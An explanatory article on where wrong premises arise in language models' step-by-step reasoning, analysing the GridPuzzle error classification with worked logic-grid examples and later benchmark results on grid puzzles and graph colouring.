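# Where wrong premises come from in the step-by-step reasoning of language models, and how their errors spread

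## Steps, premises and conclusions in a model's written reasoning

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often do better on problems that take several steps if they write out the steps before giving the answer. This intermediate writing is called the chain of thought. Each step relies on some statements, its premises, and most steps draw a conclusion from them. Because later steps build on earlier conclusions, one wrong premise can cause errors in many of the steps that follow.

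The term "chain of thought" comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few worked examples, with the reasoning written out, before a new question. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example before the question gave only an answer, but when the example included its reasoning, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Researchers soon got the same behaviour by simply telling models to think step by step.

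A chain of thought is text, not a record of the model's internal computation. Wei and colleagues warned that nobody could fully describe the computation that supports an answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped which statements in a trace rest on which others, then compared the map with a measurement of how much hiding one step shifts the model's probabilities for the later wording. For the model plotted in the paper, the measurement identified the written dependencies barely better than a guess that every step depends on its nearest neighbours. A premise is therefore something a reader finds in the written argument or has to supply to it, and it may or may not have influenced the model.

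### What counts as a step

A step is one unit of the reasoning, usually a sentence, with its premises and at most one conclusion. There is no standard way to divide a text into steps. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for stopping models once they have their answer, notes that definitions of a step vary with the model, the problem and the purpose of the research.

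Most researchers split a trace into steps wherever the model left a blank line. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) tests this practice on 200 blank lines from each of two collections of traces. Three language models judged, by majority vote, whether the thought changed across the break. It did in 33.5% and 28.0% of cases, against 2.5% and 1.0% at comparison points inside a step. The thought therefore rarely changes within a step, but around two in three blank lines fall in the middle of a continuous thought. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which describes a way of grading traces with several models, adds that blank lines also appear in the middle of code, algebra and lists of cases, and that some models hardly use them. Its method accepts a blank line as a boundary only when it follows the end of a sentence.

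Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles*, divided the reasoning into sentences. They gave each sentence one premise and one conclusion, or no conclusion if it only repeated a clue. If a sentence began with "so" or "therefore", they used the previous conclusion as its premise. Lee and colleagues used smaller units. They split a sentence in two if it calculates a value for x and then mentions a plan to double-check, because they separate calculation from planning. In *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025), a unit can be as large as a whole theorem or proof. These choices are all defensible, but they mean that "per step" error rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

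Tyagi and colleagues allowed one premise per sentence to keep the annotation simple. Most real steps need more. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, give a stricter definition. Write s₁, s₂, … for the steps of a chain, and let F(s | P) equal 1 if someone can verify step s from the set of statements P alone, and 0 otherwise. The premises of step sᵢ are then a set Pᵢ of earlier steps such that

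- F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1, so that the set is enough, and
- F(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ, so that nothing in the set is spare.

In the cafeteria problem, the premises of the step 3 + 6 = 9 are the 3 apples left over and the 6 new ones. The original 23 apples are not a premise of that step, even though the answer depends on them.

### Valid steps and sound steps

Logicians distinguish between valid and sound arguments. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, an argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and it is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The encyclopedia's example of a valid argument with false premises is that all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and all toasters are therefore time-travel devices.

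The same test applies to a single step. Suppose a model misreads the cafeteria's 23 apples as 32 and writes 32 − 20 = 12. The subtraction is correct, so the step is valid but unsound, and the premise needs correcting. If the model reads 23 correctly and writes 23 − 20 = 5, the premises are true but the step is invalid. Someone who sees only a wrong number cannot tell which error occurred. A bad step can also give the right number, because an invalid argument, or a valid one from false premises, can still have a true conclusion.

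Unstated premises can make it hard to tell whether a step is invalid or only incomplete. "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" looks invalid from its form. Some logicians make it valid by adding a hidden premise that all bachelors are unmarried, but others object to this. The same choice often comes up with language models. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step into formal logic and uses an automatic solver to check whether it follows. In the paper's running example, a model starts from the fact that Charlie was born in 2005 and writes that he is at most 18 in 2023. This does not follow from the birth year alone, so VeriCoT adds the missing premise that nobody's age exceeds the current year minus the year of birth, and the step passes.

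A generous enough reader can make almost any step valid by adding premises. Feng and colleagues point out that their solver might accept a step because it rests on "the sky is purple", so they have a language model judge whether the added premises are acceptable. That seems to me the right place to put the effort, but it means that whether a step follows and whether its premises are true are not always independent questions.

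Research on grading reasoning uses different names for the same division. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, call a step grounded if it is true to the question and any documents supplied with it, and valid if its inference contains no error. For example, the false statement that Einstein died in 1965 is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps established that he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

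### Four sources of a premise

A borrowed premise comes directly from the problem statement, like the cafeteria's 23 apples. A derived premise is the conclusion of an earlier step, like the 3 apples left after lunch, which the model then adds to 6.

A recalled premise comes from what the model learned in training. In one of the worked examples by Wei and colleagues, the question is whether a pear would sink in water, and the reasoning relies on a pear's density being about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre. The question contains no densities, so anyone checking that figure has to look outside the problem.

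An assumed premise has no support. A model may write it out ("let's assume") or leave it unstated. The cafeteria sum depends on the unstated premise that nobody ate an apple between lunch and the delivery.

Published schemes classify premises differently. Tyagi and colleagues distinguish two sources, the clues and derivation. Feng and colleagues distinguish three, which are the supplied context, common sense and earlier steps. The labels of Lee and colleagues come closest to the four above, with separate categories for restatement, reasoning, fact and assumption. However, their assumption label applies only when the text marks something as possibly untrue, so it misses unmarked assumptions. Pairs of annotators working separately applied these labels consistently, with an agreement score (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. They disagreed most often over whether a unit was reasoning.

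"Hallucinated" names a fault, so it does not belong on the list. A hallucinated premise is one that a model presents as given, or as fact, with no basis in the problem or in reality. A made-up clue is a hallucination where a borrowed premise should be, and a made-up density is one where a recalled premise should be. Lee and Hockenmaier found that the most common definition of hallucination covers nonsense as well as unfaithfulness to the source, while some researchers use the word only for content that the source does not support.

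### The hotel puzzle

A puzzle from the appendix of Tyagi and colleagues is small enough to solve in full. Four guests (Owens, Parker, Underwood and Zamora) stay in four rooms (114, 124, 314 and 320) for 2, 3, 4 and 5 days. No guest, room or length of stay occurs twice. The clues, slightly reworded, are:

1. Underwood has room 114.
2. The guest in room 320 stays one day fewer than Underwood.
3. Owens stays 3 days.
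4. Parker stays one day longer than the guest in room 314.

In the table, "pairing" stands for the rule that guests, rooms and lengths of stay match one to one.

| Step | Conclusion | Borrowed | Derived | Recalled | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Underwood does not stay 2 days | clue 2, pairing | – | 2 − 1 = 1 | – |
| 2 | Parker does not stay 2 days | clue 4, pairing | – | 2 − 1 = 1 | – |
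| 3 | Zamora stays 2 days | clue 3, pairing | steps 1, 2 | – | – |
| 4 | If so, the guest in 314 stays 4 days | clue 4 | – | 5 − 1 = 4 | Parker stays 5 days |
| 5 | If so, Underwood is in 314 | clue 3, pairing | steps 3, 4 | – | Parker stays 5 days |
| 6 | Parker does not stay 5 days | clue 1, pairing | step 5 | – | the assumption, now rejected |
| 7 | Parker stays 4 days | clue 3, pairing | steps 2, 6 | – | – |
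| 8 | Underwood stays 5 days | clue 3, pairing | steps 3, 7 | – | – |
| 9 | Parker is in 320 | clue 2, pairing | steps 7, 8 | 5 − 1 = 4 | – |
| 10 | Owens is in 314 | clues 3 and 4, pairing | step 7 | 4 − 1 = 3 | – |
| 11 | Zamora is in 124 | clue 1, pairing | steps 9, 10 | – | – |

The solution is therefore Zamora for 2 days in 124, Owens for 3 in 314, Parker for 4 in 320 and Underwood for 5 in 114.

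Sorting the premises takes some judgement even in this example. The puzzle's rules only forbid using an option twice, and getting from there to a one-to-one pairing takes a little counting, so a strict annotator could call the pairing a derived premise. A step can also have more than one minimal set of premises. Step 7 could rest on step 3 instead of step 2, since Zamora's 2 days also rule out 2 days for Parker. The recalled column contains only arithmetic because grid puzzles need no outside knowledge, so an error classification built on these puzzles will reveal little about misremembered facts.

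Steps 4 and 5 are hard to classify because they are false but the reasoning is sound. Parker does not stay 5 days and Underwood is not in 314, but the reasoning supposes something false in order to refute it. Tyagi and colleagues' annotators judged premises and conclusions against the finished solution, and by that standard both steps look wrong. Lee and colleagues argue that errors which follow from a deliberately false assumption need separate treatment.

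### Short chains and long traces

The chains that models wrote between 2022 and 2024 were mostly short and ran in one direction. On the grid puzzles, GPT-4 averaged about 21 steps. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such chains, which follow a single approach and cannot recover if it fails, with the output of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning that ends in a correct answer. The resulting traces are much longer. The model tries an approach, checks it, drops it, writes "wait" or "alternatively" and starts again. In Lee and colleagues' data, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, averaged 455.6 units per trace on competition mathematics. Across their traces, they counted an average of 19.1 checks of intermediate steps and 6.1 checks of a finished answer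 per trace.

An error count means something different in a long trace than in a short chain. A wrong statement in a short chain usually stays in the argument for the answer, but in a long trace the model may later correct it or abandon the whole attempt. Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of the erroneous steps in reasoning models had no connection to the final answer. Length also distorts the error rate. When Belkhiter and colleagues asked models for their current best answer after every step, the correct answer appeared on average within the first third of the steps on problems the models got right. Much of the remainder was checking, which adds correct steps that dilute the error rate and stray mistakes that don't affect the answer. Error counts also come mainly from open models, since many commercial developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

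## The grid-puzzle classification of wrong premises

Tyagi and colleagues studied the older, shorter kind of reasoning chain, in which a model goes through a puzzle once and then fills in a table of answers. A score for the finished table cannot show where the reasoning went wrong, so they labelled each sentence by whether its premise and its conclusion were right. When the premise was wrong, they also recorded whether it came from the clues or from the model's own earlier work.

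Their 274 puzzles, collectively called GridPuzzle, come from Puzzle Baron's Logic Puzzles. The smallest have three categories with four options each, like the hotel puzzle, and the largest have four categories with six options each. Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2025) calculated in *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* that a grid with m categories of n options can be filled in (n!)^(m−1) ways if one ignores the clues. That makes 576 ways for the hotel puzzle and about 373 million for the largest puzzles, so even a low score is well above guessing.

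### The labels

Every sentence gets one of five broad labels. In four of them, WW, WR, RW and RR, the first letter shows whether the premise is right (R) or wrong (W), and the second shows the same for the conclusion. For example, RW marks a sentence that draws a false conclusion from a true premise. The fifth label, NC, is for sentences that draw no conclusion, such as one that only repeats a clue.

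A wrong premise also gets a number. Numbers 1 to 3 are for premises that the model took directly from a clue. Numbers 4 to 6 are for "derived" premises, which it inferred from the clues or from earlier conclusions. The last column of the table gives a made-up example of each kind of wrong step for the hotel puzzle. In the correct solution, Zamora stays 2 days in room 124, Owens stays 3 days in room 314, Parker stays 4 days in room 320, and Underwood stays 5 days in room 114.

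| Code | Source | Fault | Example of a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clues | Hallucination: the model distorts a clue or makes one up | "By clue 3, Owens stays 2 days, so Zamora does not stay 2 days." |
| 2 | clues | Incomplete information: the clue is correct but does not settle the conclusion | "Parker stays one day longer than the guest in 314, so Parker stays 5 days." |
| 3 | clues | Assumption: the premise relates to a clue but goes beyond it | "For clue 2, let's assume Owens has room 320, so Underwood stays 4 days." |
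| 4 | derived | Error propagation: the premise is an earlier wrong conclusion | "We found that Underwood stays 4 days, so Parker does not stay 4 days." |
| 5 | derived | Incomplete information: the earlier result is correct but does not settle the conclusion | "Neither Underwood nor Parker stays 2 days, so Parker stays 5 days." |
| 6 | derived | Wrong assumption: the model openly assumes something and derives it badly | "Zamora stays 2 days, so we can assume Zamora has room 320. Underwood then stays 3 days." |

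Some of the categories are hard to tell apart. The paper defines hallucination twice, once as information absent from the clues and once as information that is distorted or made up. The misread "2 days" in the first row fits only the second definition. A sentence that begins "let's assume" could be labeled 3 or 6, depending on whether the annotator connects it with a clue or with an earlier result.

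Each wrong conclusion gets one of three letters. The letter b, error propagation, means that the conclusion is wrong only because the premise was wrong. The letter c, wrong elimination, means that the model failed to rule out options correctly, as in "Owens stays 3 days and Underwood cannot stay 2, so Parker stays 2", where the model overlooks Zamora. All other wrong conclusions get the letter a, wrong reasoning. Wrong elimination is specific to grid puzzles, and a team with some of the same members later drew up a separate scheme for legal reasoning.

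WW sentences get both a number and a letter, which allows 18 combinations. WR sentences need only the number and RW sentences only the letter, so there are 27 possible error codes. The step in the first row of the table is 1b, since its conclusion would follow if Owens did stay 2 days. The second is 2a, because the clue is true but the conclusion does not follow. The fourth is 4b, the standard case of a propagated error, where the model reasons correctly from an earlier mistake. In a 4a or 4c step, the model starts from an earlier mistake and then makes another.

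The classification uses "error propagation" in two senses. The number 4 means that the premise came from a wrong earlier step. The letter b means only that a wrong premise made the conclusion of the same sentence wrong, so a sentence labeled 1b may be the first mistake in its chain.

### How the team applied the labels

Tyagi and colleagues derived the categories from the models' reasoning chains. They first read 30 chains, one from each of five models on each of six puzzles, and listed the errors they found. They then read another 30, revised the list, and repeated this until they had read 150 chains and found no new kinds of error. Five annotators did the labelling and checked each other's work to settle disagreements.

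The annotators followed a guideline of 12 rules. They had to judge the premise and the conclusion of each sentence independently, and could mark either one wrong only if it violated the finished solution. They had to settle the broad label before looking at the numbers and letters, and they did not have to solve the puzzle.

Labelling all 1,370 chains by hand, five for each puzzle, would have taken too long, so the team used GPT-4o. They gave it the rules, the definitions, an order of preference for ambiguous cases, one chain that people had labelled, and the puzzle with its solution. To check the results, the researchers drew 20 chains at random from those they had labelled themselves. GPT-4o's labels agreed with theirs on about 86% of the steps.

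The 86% agreement covers all steps, most of which contain no error. If four in five steps were error-free and the two sides always agreed on those, they would reach 86% overall while agreeing on only three in ten of the rest, where the codes for premise faults appear. Tyagi and colleagues do not report agreement on those steps separately, so agreement on where wrong premises came from could be much lower than 86% or just as high.

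### What the 2024 models got wrong

The five models were GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, in the versions available in April 2024. A puzzle counted as solved only if every entry in the final table was right. GPT-4 did best, solving 14 of the 274 puzzles (5.11%). Llama-2-13B solved one, and a version of Llama-2 with five times as many parameters solved two.

The individual steps scored much higher than the tables. To score them, the researchers had GPT-4o reduce the conclusions in each step to pairs, such as "Sam – 2015" or "Sam – not 2014", and check the pairs against the solution. They averaged the results within each step and then over the chain. The scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.64, depending on the model and the size of the grid. GPT-4 averaged 0.59, Gemini 0.58 and Mistral 0.27.

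These scores are hard to interpret because excluding an option is much easier than picking the right one. With four options, a random "Sam is not X" is true three times in four, and a random "Sam is X" only once in four. A chain of random exclusions would score about 0.75, more than any of the models, and Mistral's 0.27 is roughly what random pairings would score. Shorter chains can also score higher. Gemini wrote about 15 steps per puzzle, compared with GPT-4's 21, and Tyagi and colleagues suggest that this gave it fewer chances to go wrong.

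Part of the gap between steps and tables comes from where errors occur in the chains. Correct reasoning steps were mostly in the first half, and steps with a wrong premise or conclusion were mostly in the second. Early mistakes may accumulate, or the early steps may be easier because they use one clue at a time, while later ones have to combine several results. The most common errors suggest that both happen. The top two codes are a and c under RW, wrong reasoning and wrong elimination from right premises, so many errors were new. Seven of the ten most common codes are for WW sentences (1a, 4a, 4b, 4c, 5a, 5c and 6a), and three of those seven involve a premise inherited from an earlier mistake. The last of the ten is 3 under WR, an assumption followed by a right conclusion.

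A list of common errors does not show which of them cause the model to fail a puzzle. *TopoBench*, which uses a set of puzzles about connected paths, closed loops and symmetrical regions, labelled 750 chains, picked out four kinds of error as possible causes of failure, and tested each with a targeted intervention. Tyagi and colleagues did not test their categories this way.

They tested whether better prompts would help by giving GPT-4 Turbo the 60 puzzles of the smallest size, first with the ordinary prompt and then with five other methods. The new prompts included warnings about the errors they had found.

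| Method | What the model does | Puzzles solved, of 60 | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | reasons step by step | 12 | 0.61 |
| Plan-and-Solve | writes a plan, then follows it | 9 | 0.62 |
| Self-correct | checks and revises its solution | 10 | 0.59 |
| Self-discover | picks a reasoning strategy from a list, then applies it | 13 | 0.65 |
| Feedback-Learning | follows instructions about the commonest errors and how to fix them | 10 | 0.59 |
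| Program of Thought | writes a program to solve the puzzle | 10 | – |

A difference of one to three puzzles in 60 could easily be chance, so the table does not show that any method helped or hurt. It does suggest that warning GPT-4 about its typical errors was not enough to prevent them. The Program of Thought result is weak evidence about whether programming would help, because the researchers had a language model predict the program's output instead of running the program.

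The table also shows how much the overall score depended on puzzle size. If the 12 puzzles solved with the ordinary prompt are among the 14 that GPT-4 solved, it solved only two of the other 214.

### How later models do

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Schrader and colleagues tested newer open models on the same puzzles in 2025. Llama-3.3 70B solved 9.1% of them by reasoning in text. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate its long reasoning, solved between 4.4% and 21.9%. The best result, 55.5%, came from a version of Llama that the team had trained to translate the clues into a logic programming language. A separate solver program then found the answer.

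Most of the evidence on stronger models comes from a similar benchmark, introduced in *ZebraLogic* (2025). Its 1,000 puzzles range from two houses with two properties each to six houses with six, and it also counts a puzzle as solved only if every cell is right. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a model with only four billion parameters solved 35.2% of these puzzles with its long reasoning switched off and 81.0% with it on. The top score on LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* leaderboard is 97.3%, from a much larger Qwen3 model that also reasons at length, so puzzles of this size and style are close to solved.

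The length allowed for an answer greatly affects how many puzzles a model solves. Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, limited models to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer on the same benchmark. Under that limit, a Qwen3 thinking model with four billion parameters solved 27.5% of the puzzles overall and none in the two largest size groups. It probably ran out of tokens before it reached an answer.

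The wording of the clues matters too. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini on puzzles with five irrelevant clues added, and the model solved 42% of those with a 4 × 5 grid. On the older benchmark, it had solved 88% of a group of puzzles that included this size. Something besides the irrelevant clues must also have made the new puzzles harder, because the paper measured the clues' effect at about 15 percentage points, give or take 7, and the gap is 46 points. The paper nevertheless attributes the whole gap to the irrelevant clues. Other kinds of grid puzzle also remained difficult even with longer reasoning. In *TopoBench*, the strongest models solved fewer than a quarter of the hard puzzles.

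All these results come from counting finished tables. They show that models now make fewer fatal errors on grid puzzles, but someone would have to read the reasoning chains to learn whether the remaining errors come from misread clues, bad assumptions or earlier mistakes.

### The weight-loss chain

The paper's appendix contains a chain by GPT-4 that people labelled sentence by sentence. Four friends (Raymond, Stuart, Tom and Wesley) lost 3, 5, 7 and 9 pounds on four diets (caveman, dairy-free, gluten-free and vegan). The clues, slightly reworded, are:

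1. Stuart lost 4 pounds more than the vegan dieter.
2. The gluten-free dieter lost 2 pounds more than Raymond.
3. Stuart lost 7 pounds.
4. Whoever lost 7 pounds is either the caveman dieter or Raymond.
5. Wesley lost 5 pounds.

The solution pairs Raymond with 3 and vegan, Wesley with 5 and gluten-free, Stuart with 7 and caveman, and Tom with 9 and dairy-free. GPT-4 swapped Wesley's and Tom's diets but got everything else right. The table paraphrases its reasoning.

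| Sentence | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stuart lost 7 pounds (clue 3) | RR |
| 2 | The vegan dieter lost 3 | RR |
| 3 | Stuart is the caveman dieter or is Raymond (clue 4) | RR |
| 4 | Stuart is the caveman dieter | RR |
| 5 | The gluten-free dieter lost 2 more than Raymond (clue 2) | RR |
| 6 | The only possibility is 9 for the gluten-free dieter and 7 for Raymond | RW-c |
| 7 | But Stuart lost 7 and is not Raymond, so clue 2 needs another look later | RR |
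| 8 | Wesley lost 5 (clue 5) | RR |
| 9 | Tom is the only person left, so he lost 9 | WR-2 |
| 10 | Only dairy-free is left for Wesley, so Tom is gluten-free | RW-c |
| 11 | The vegan diet belongs to whoever lost 3 | RR |
| 12 | With Stuart on caveman, Wesley on dairy-free and Tom on gluten-free, Raymond lost 3 and is vegan | WW-4b |

Sentence 6 is wrong, but the next sentence takes into account that Stuart already has the 7 pounds, and GPT-4 never uses the wrong result again.

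Sentence 9 describes Tom as "being the only person left", but Raymond is also left, as are two numbers, 3 and 9. The conclusion that Tom lost 9 pounds is still right, because clue 2 says that somebody lost 2 pounds more than Raymond, so Raymond cannot have lost 9. GPT-4 had quoted clue 2 four sentences earlier but did not use it here. The annotators chose WR-2, a right conclusion from incomplete information in the clues. That fairly describes the missing clue, but not the false statement that only Tom is left. The choice of WR-2 is also debatable because the sentence relies partly on the vegan dieter's 3 pounds. GPT-4 had derived that figure in sentence 2, and a derived premise would make the error WR-5.

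The mistake that reaches the final table is in sentence 10. If Raymond lost 3 pounds, clue 2 implies that Wesley, who lost 5, is the gluten-free dieter. GPT-4 instead writes that dairy-free is the only diet left for Wesley. This contradicts the solution, so under the team's rules the sentence has a wrong premise. The annotators labelled its premise right, presumably because they took the premise to be that Tom lost 9 pounds, which is a true statement in the same sentence. Because the annotation allows only one premise per sentence, the label depends on which one the annotator picks.

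In sentence 12, GPT-4 uses the wrong diets for Wesley and Tom, which it took from sentence 10. The conclusion, that Raymond lost 3 pounds and is vegan, matches the solution. Under the rules, this would be WR-4, but the annotators chose WW-4b, which fits only if the two wrong diets count as part of the conclusion.

Three of the four error labels in the chain could have been different under the team's own rules. This is because each sentence contains several claims and the scheme has only one slot for the premise and one for the conclusion, not because the annotators were careless.

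### Hard cases

The annotators compare premises with the solution, so they count a made-up premise as correct if it happens to be true. For example, a model working on the hotel puzzle might write "From clue 1, Parker has room 320". Clue 1 is about Underwood and room 114, so the model has made this up, but the premise is correct under the rules because Parker does have room 320. Annotators apply the hallucination code to an invented clue only if it is false.

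Models may well rely on premises of this sort. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) compares puzzles whose solutions fit a stereotype with puzzles whose solutions are neutral or go against one. On 4 × 4 grids, most of the models it tested got almost no puzzles completely right, and the few they did solve were mostly stereotypical. If a model uses a stereotype to decide who goes where, no clue supports its premise, but the premise still counts as right whenever the solution fits the stereotype.

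A logic solver does not automatically solve this problem. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), which uses a solver to supervise individual reasoning steps, notes that grid puzzles translate cleanly into symbols. But a grid puzzle has exactly one solution, so anything true of that solution follows from the full set of clues. A solver given all the clues will accept "Parker has room 320", as the annotators would. To expose the guess, the solver must be given only the clues and earlier steps that the model relied on, and someone has to identify those first.

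Incomplete premises raise the opposite difficulty. In "Parker stays one day longer than the guest in 314, so Parker stays 5 days", the premise is true, so it cannot violate the solution and cannot be wrong under the rules. Yet codes 2 and 5 apply only to wrong premises. In terms of validity and soundness, this is an invalid step from a true premise. RW-a and WW-2a describe it equally well, and the rules do not determine which to use. Annotators who have not solved the puzzle may also find it hard to tell whether a premise is enough to support the conclusion.

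Missing information is easier to tell from false information when a solver works on the whole set of clues. In Skaisgiris and colleagues' system, a language model translates the clues and a solver looks for solutions. If there are none, the model has made at least one clue too strict, for example by inventing a restriction. If there are several, it has lost or weakened a clue. The model then gets this feedback and tries again. The test misses any misread clue that still leaves exactly one solution.

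The labels for restated clues are inconsistent. In the weight-loss chain, "From clue 3, we know Stuart lost 7 lbs" is an RR. But in the example chain that people labelled for GPT-4o, a sentence that restates clue 6 in the same way is an NC, and GPT-4o followed that example on the hotel puzzle. This affects some of the findings, because Tyagi and colleagues took GPT-4's high share of RR steps (over 46%) as a sign of strong reasoning and Gemini's high share of NC steps (over 55%) as a sign that it spent few steps on reasoning. GPT-4o's labels may be consistent with each other, because they all come from the same instructions. But if the people in the 20-chain check labelled restated clues as RR, some of the disagreement in that check is about how to label those clues rather than about errors.

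The label a step gets can depend on which statement is taken as its premise. In its attempt at the hotel puzzle, Llama-2 wrote a sentence that begins "Since Underwood is staying for 2 days" and concludes that Underwood is staying for 2 days. No clue gives Underwood 2 days, and the correct number is 5. GPT-4o recorded the premise as "Underwood is in room 114", which is true and comes from the previous sentence, and labelled the step RW-a, wrong reasoning. As written, however, the sentence has a false premise that Llama-2 made up, and its conclusion follows trivially because it repeats that premise. That would make the step WW-1b, a hallucination. GPT-4o's own explanation, that the step "assumes" the 2 days without enough information, points towards code 3, an assumption. The choice of label affects estimates of how often models invent premises.

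The scheme also handles proof by contradiction badly. In the correct hotel solution, steps 4 to 6 suppose that Parker stays 5 days and then reject that assumption. The scheme would label these steps WW-3b, WW-4b and WR-4, although the reasoning contains no errors.

### Sources and faults as a grid

Many of these difficulties arise because the six numbered codes mix two distinctions, where a premise came from and what was wrong with it. "Hallucination" describes a fault, "assumption" describes a source, and "error propagation" describes both. "Incomplete information" describes only whether a premise is enough for the conclusion, not its source or whether it is true.

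The table below separates the two questions by listing the four sources of a premise in rows and the faults in columns. The numbers show where the codes of Tyagi and colleagues fit.

| Source | False | True, but the model had no good reason for it | True and supported, but not enough for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed | a misread or invented clue (1) | an invented clue that matches the solution | a clue that leaves other options open (2) |
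| Derived | a wrong earlier conclusion (4) | a right conclusion from bad reasoning, such as Tom's 9 pounds | an earlier result that leaves other options open (5) |
| Recalled | a misremembered fact | a stereotype that happens to fit | a fact that does not settle the matter |
| Assumed | a wrong guess (3, 6) | a lucky guess | – |

The last cell is empty because an assumption, by definition, has no support. The middle column has no numbers because everything in it agrees with the solution. The row for recalled premises has no numbers either. In these puzzles, recalled premises are mostly simple sums, and an annotator would probably classify a wrong sum as wrong reasoning.

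The grid also regroups the ten most common errors. Codes 5a and 5c move out of the group with wrong premises and join a and c, because all four describe a bad inference from something true. Six codes with false premises remain: 1a, 3, 4a, 4b, 4c and 6a. Three of these (4a, 4b and 4c) involve an inherited mistake, but the model reasons correctly from it only in 4b. In 4a and 4c it adds a new mistake. This may mean that a model which has gone wrong once tends to keep reasoning badly. It may also mean that GPT-4o, which had to decide in each case whether the conclusion would have followed from the false premise, often did not work that out, and the codes alone are not enough to tell.

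*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives a shorter list of errors for the same type of puzzle. It includes misinterpreting the problem, which belongs in the first cell of the grid, and unfaithful deduction, where a conclusion is inconsistent with the given facts. The list does not separate new mistakes from inherited ones. The remaining category is partial deduction, where the model draws only one of several available conclusions. It has no counterpart among the premise faults, because nothing in the step is wrong, but a later step may need a conclusion that the model left out. GPT-4 made a similar omission with Tom when it quoted clue 2 without concluding that Raymond could not have lost 9 pounds, a premise it needed four sentences later.

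## Premises borrowed from the problem statement

Models miscopy premises from the problem statement, even though these should be the safest kind because the model only has to copy them. Some reasoning models have called solvable puzzles impossible because they added a constraint that the puzzle does not contain. On long lists of instructions, some models lose track of which instruction they are on more often than they miscalculate.

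### Four copying faults

A model can alter a statement from the problem, attach it to the wrong item, invent one or leave one out. Tyagi and colleagues use a single hallucination label for both distorted and made-up clues in grid puzzles.

To tell these errors apart, a reader can first identify the statement the model was copying, often from a clue number, a quotation or a place in a list. If the premise differs from that statement, the model altered the statement. If nothing points to a particular statement, the reader can look for the same content elsewhere in the problem. If it belongs to another item there, the model attached it to the wrong one, and if it appears nowhere, the model invented it. An omission leaves no false copy to examine, so the reader has to find the statements in the problem that the step did not use and check whether the conclusion still holds when they are included.

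The table applies this test to the hotel puzzle.

| Fault | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | "By clue 4, Parker stays one day less than the guest in 314." | Clue 4 has "one day longer" |
| Wrong item | "Zamora stays 3 days." | Clue 3 gives the 3 days to Owens |
| Invented | "Owens has room 124." | No clue mentions room 124 or Owens's room |
| Left out | "Nothing fixes Owens's stay, so Owens could stay 2 days." | Clue 3 fixes it at 3 days |

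A swapped name can fall under either of the first two rows. "Zamora has room 114" counts as an altered clue if the model cites clue 1, and as a fact attached to the wrong guest if it cites nothing.

Inventing a constraint can make a model rule out the correct solution, while leaving one out can make it accept a false solution. The fault that researchers find therefore depends partly on the task they choose and the wrong answers they examine.

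### Invented edges in graph colouring

In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) tested reasoning models on graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some of them. Colouring it means giving each vertex a colour so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The prompts listed every edge, so anyone can check a model's claims about edges against the list.

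The main set has 500 random eight-vertex graphs to be coloured with four colours. There are 50 graphs for each number of edges from 14 to 23, out of a possible 28, and 306 of the 500 have a valid colouring. Each problem came in two versions. In "Math", the vertices are numbered from 0 to 7. In "Friends", they are eight people, from Alice to Heather, who don't want to wear the same colour shirt as any of their friends. Each model answered each version five times, giving 5,000 answers per model. The models were DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta, and OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. The answers from o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came from the pair's earlier study, *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025).

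Error rates varied widely. On problems with a valid colouring, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time with the Math wording and more than 20% with the Friends wording. At its highest effort setting, o3-mini made no mistakes in 2,500 Math answers and two in 2,500 Friends answers. Almost every model's most common mistake was to answer "impossible" when a colouring existed.

One of the paper's sample problems shows how a single invented edge can lead to this mistake. Vertices 1, 2, 3 and 5 all share edges with one another, so they use up the four colours. Vertex 7 shares edges with 1, 2 and 3 but not with 5, so it can take 5's colour, and the other vertices are then easy to colour. If a model adds an edge between 5 and 7, five vertices all need different colours, and it follows correctly from this false premise that four colours are not enough.

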